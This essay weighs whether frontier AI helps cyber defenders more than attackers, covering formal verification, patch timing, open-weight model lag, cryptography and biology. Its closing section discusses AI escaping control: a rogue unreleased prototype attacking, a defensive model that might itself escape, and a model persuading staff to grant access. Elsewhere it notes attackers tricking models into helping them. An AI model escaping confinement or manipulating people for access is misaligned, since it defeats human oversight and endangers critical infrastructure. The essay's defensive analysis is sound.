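In one of Lohn's examples, a strong defensive AI finds and closes a million likely ways into a system, while a weaker attacking AI finds only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if any of its thousand is not among the million the defender closed.

The attacker's chance of finding a way in that the defender has missed depends on how their searches overlap. Suppose the defender has closed 99.9 percent of all the ways in and the attacker finds a thousand of them at random. The chance that at least one of the thousand is still open is 63 percent. If the defender has closed 99.99 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Lohn also considers the possibility that a stronger AI finds everything a weaker one would find, and more. In that case, an attacker with a weaker AI than the defender's has no way in.

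Being ahead is therefore worth far more if the searches overlap completely than if they are random. If they are random, a defender can also make progress by running an existing model for longer or on more of the defender's software. Real searches probably fall between the two, but nobody has measured where.

Whether a new model helps defenders also depends on what it is better at. Lohn observed that much defensive work is not difficult: changing settings, installing updates, following standards and checking alerts. But there is an enormous amount of it, and defenders can tolerate fewer mistakes than attackers, who depend more on originality. A model that has more original ideas but makes just as many mistakes may therefore help attackers more. Lohn wanted AI developers to earn more recognition for reliability than for novelty.

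A better model doesn't help with a task that a weaker one already does well. This fits the NCSC's judgement that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the autumn attacks it had seen. A hospital with thousands of old passwords to remove needs software that will remove them all without locking out its doctors, and that software doesn't have to be capable of inventing a new kind of attack.

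### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

The best evidence that AI can strengthen defence comes from formal verification, which means stating exactly what a program must or must not do and proving mathematically that it complies. This used to be too slow for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company. The libraries already had "fuzz tests", which run a program on a huge variety of inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these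 tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, and prepared fixes. One of the bugs was in libexpat, a library that reads a common type of data file. Certain inputs could make the library write beyond the memory set aside for them, a flaw that attackers can sometimes use to take over a program.

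A proof can rule out a flaw of this kind. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a customer's name. A tester can try long names and strange characters but cannot try every input, because an input of just 100 bytes can take more than 10^240 forms. A proof is based on the program's instructions instead. If the program always rejects names longer than 64 bytes before copying them, every name it copies will fit, including names nobody has thought of. An attacker with a much better model therefore gains nothing by searching for an exception.

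A patch removes a flaw that somebody has already found. The next model may find another flaw a few lines away, or a way around the patch, and defenders then need a model at least as good to find it first. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proofs could free defenders from having to keep up in this way, though Galois sells verification.

Proofs also reduce the need to trust the AI that writes them. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but a separate program called Lean checked every step and would have rejected a false one. The parts that people had to trust came to about 26,000 lines, 0.4 percent of the length of the proof. The objection that defensive AI may share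 the attacker's faults is much weaker for this job, because a faulty or even hostile model can't easily get a false proof past the checker.

### What the proofs leave out

The 123 libraries may still have vulnerabilities. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply only to 239 entry points, in a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most computers use other chips. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a proof covering a whole program on x86, which is much more common than RISC-V but harder to model. It was a first result, on a far smaller scale than Anthropic's.

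The larger problem is deciding what to prove. A banking program that never crashes can still send money to the wrong people. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes describing what the software should do and what it can assume. Even a good description can leave something out. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a memory flaw in the supporting code underneath it.

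Lohn had anticipated this. He wrote that even a superintelligent AI could not directly break software proved secure, but might find unexpected ways to make the proof's assumptions false. An attacker could exploit a defect in the chip, for example, or persuade an employee to hand over a password. Defenders would still be better off, because they could concentrate on protecting fewer things.

The proofs are also the strongest evidence that defence has benefited from more capable models. In December 2025, Willison (2025) passed on a prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Less than a year later, Keles (2026) thought this had happened, although he still doesn't assume in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a verified system is correct. If AI companies had stopped improving their models in 2024, defenders would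 probably have waited much longer for proofs on this scale.

Existing models could write proofs for many more libraries, so defenders don't necessarily need the models of 2028 now. Some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with the models' abilities. For example, a proof doesn't protect a hospital that is still running the old code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, by the Substack writer astrangeattractor, recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the beginning how to get people to adopt the verified versions.

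### When repairs cause harm

Most software won't be proved correct for years, so defenders will go on patching it. Patches can help attackers because they show where the flaw was, and browser makers often publish the patched code before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned such patches to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. By comparison, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites 2017 research that found turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average.

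This is a reason to install patches quickly, but rushing can cause failures of its own. In mid-November 2026, major banks, technology companies and airlines suffered outages. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the effort to patch flaws, which defenders were finding faster than ever with AI scanners. He said institutions were taking systems down to upgrade them and some were "not coming back as expected", Greig and Smalley reported. In other cases, one system failed to hand over properly to another.

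Clayton's explanation is plausible, but he had a reason to reassure people that nobody was attacking them, and he gave no figures for how many outages came from patches. If he is right, AI defence caused the kind of interruptions to banking and flights that people fear from an AI attack, because it found flaws faster than institutions could safely repair them.

A more capable model could add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Suppose each new generation of models uncovers another 500 flaws in a bank's software, and the bank can test and install 100 repairs a month. The bank keeps up if a new generation arrives every six months, since it can make 600 repairs in that time. If one arrives every four months, it can make only 400 and falls another 100 behind with each generation. Better AI could also speed up the testing, but the bank would still have to find a time to restart its payment system.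 Lohn recommends public funding for "live patching", which repairs a program without stopping it.

### A head start of six or seven months

The argument for staying at the frontier depends heavily on timing. If defenders get a strong model before attackers do, they can find and repair the flaws it reveals before anyone else can see them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months for two slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so defenders would be prudent to plan on the shorter estimate.

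A developer's lead helps only the defenders who have access to its model. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and open-weight models match it in July. A water company that gets access in January and needs four months for repairs will finish with two months to spare. One that gets access in May will be exposed from July until September. A more powerful model in January would not help the second company, but access to the same model four months earlier would let it finish its repairs before July.

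A public release in January could remove defenders' lead, because attackers can buy access from illegal resellers and trick the model into helping them. This is the argument for staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to defenders first. By early April 2026, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers, as Willison noted at the time. OpenAI's limits on who can use its models' hacking abilities serve the same purpose. Both policies are compatible with using AI more widely while releasing its most dangerous abilities more slowly.

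The best argument for continuing to advance is that the leaders would lose their lead if they stopped. If American companies halted today and developers of open-weight models kept up their pace, open-weight models would catch up by the middle of 2027, and attackers might later have better models than defenders. But a halt might also slow open-weight developers, because some of their progress may depend on training models on the answers of stronger ones. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. An agreement that also covered open-weight models would protect defenders better, but it would be much harder to reach.

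Faster progress doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months, or eight points on its index. If everyone progressed twice as fast and the gap stayed at eight points, the lead would shrink to two months. A utility that takes three months to install a repair would then have too little time, even though its defensive AI had improved.

The timing argument supports staying ahead of attackers and giving defenders early access, but not developing AI as fast as possible or selling each new model to the public as soon as it is ready.

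### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

The remedy for the danger AI had found was already available. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published new cryptographic standards to protect data from future quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses did not affect them. Organisations therefore need to replace the old cryptography with methods that people designed before these AI models existed. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum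 cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the government's call to switch as soon as possible.

Switching from the old methods is mostly a job for engineers, who have to find every place where a bank or a hospital uses them. Existing AI models can help with the search. A stronger model would find the danger sooner, but it wouldn't make every supplier update its equipment.

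Supporters of frontier AI can fairly reply that stronger models found the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The weaknesses already existed, and it is much better for a company to disclose them than for a thief to exploit them first. But the companies found them by testing models they had not released. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography, which is a form of restraint.

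The time available may be short. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They haven't said when they made the discoveries. If it was in September 2026, and open-weight models are as far behind in this kind of mathematics as in hacking, anyone might be able to repeat the discoveries by March or April 2027. The two companies that knew first could still be switching then, and most organisations will take longer. Switching also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied and could decrypt later.

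The new standards could also have weaknesses. Lohn points out that experts believe most encryption is hard to break but haven't proved it. That is a good reason to keep testing the new standards with the strongest models available. Such testing would justify a few closely guarded research projects more easily than a race to sell the models to a billion people.

### Biology

A head start helps defenders much less in biology than in software, because a remedy takes far longer to reach people than a software fix takes to reach computers. A six-month lead might be enough to design a vaccine, but not to vaccinate the world against a virus that hasn't appeared yet.

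Warning time may be no longer in biology than in hacking, however. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a test in which GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that helped Hugging Face, refused none of the biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and hacking. Its willingness to answer doesn't show that it can guide somebody all the way to a working weapon, but if GLM-5.2 can do so, its developer can't withdraw it.

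Physical defences, such as the air filters Buterin recommends, matter more here. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.4 others, always in shared indoor air. If filters cleaned that air three times as fast, they would cut the amount of virus in it to about a third, so each person would infect roughly 0.8 others and the outbreak would shrink. Real outbreaks also spread through close contact and in places without filters, so the benefit would be smaller. But the filters would work equally well whether the virus was natural or designed by the most capable AI model.

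More capable AI could help defenders design vaccines and drugs faster. But it could also help an attacker design a virus, and the attacker doesn't need to run clinical trials. Until physical defences are in place, withholding dangerous biological abilities probably helps defenders more than advancing those abilities would.

### Loss of control

The timing argument assumes that responsible companies have the best models first and that attackers get them later. After a loss of control, defenders may not have this head start. In July 2026 the main attacker was a prototype that OpenAI had never released, so Hugging Face could not have bought a model as good.

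A stronger model built to stop an escaped one might escape too, so a developer who keeps a model one generation ahead for defence is running the system most likely to cause the next emergency. Better monitoring of existing models and stronger barriers around them don't have this drawback. An untrusted AI could also help by writing a proof that the software confining another AI has no flaws of a certain kind, and a simple program could check the proof.

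Those barriers would still depend on the people and machines around them. A model that can't break the software might persuade an employee to give it access. Lohn recommends that critical systems keep manual controls, and that operators keep practising with them, so that people can carry on when the computers fail. A water company that can open its valves by hand has some protection against a rogue AI of any ability. It would lose that protection if it bought a more capable AI to run the plant and then dismissed its operators.
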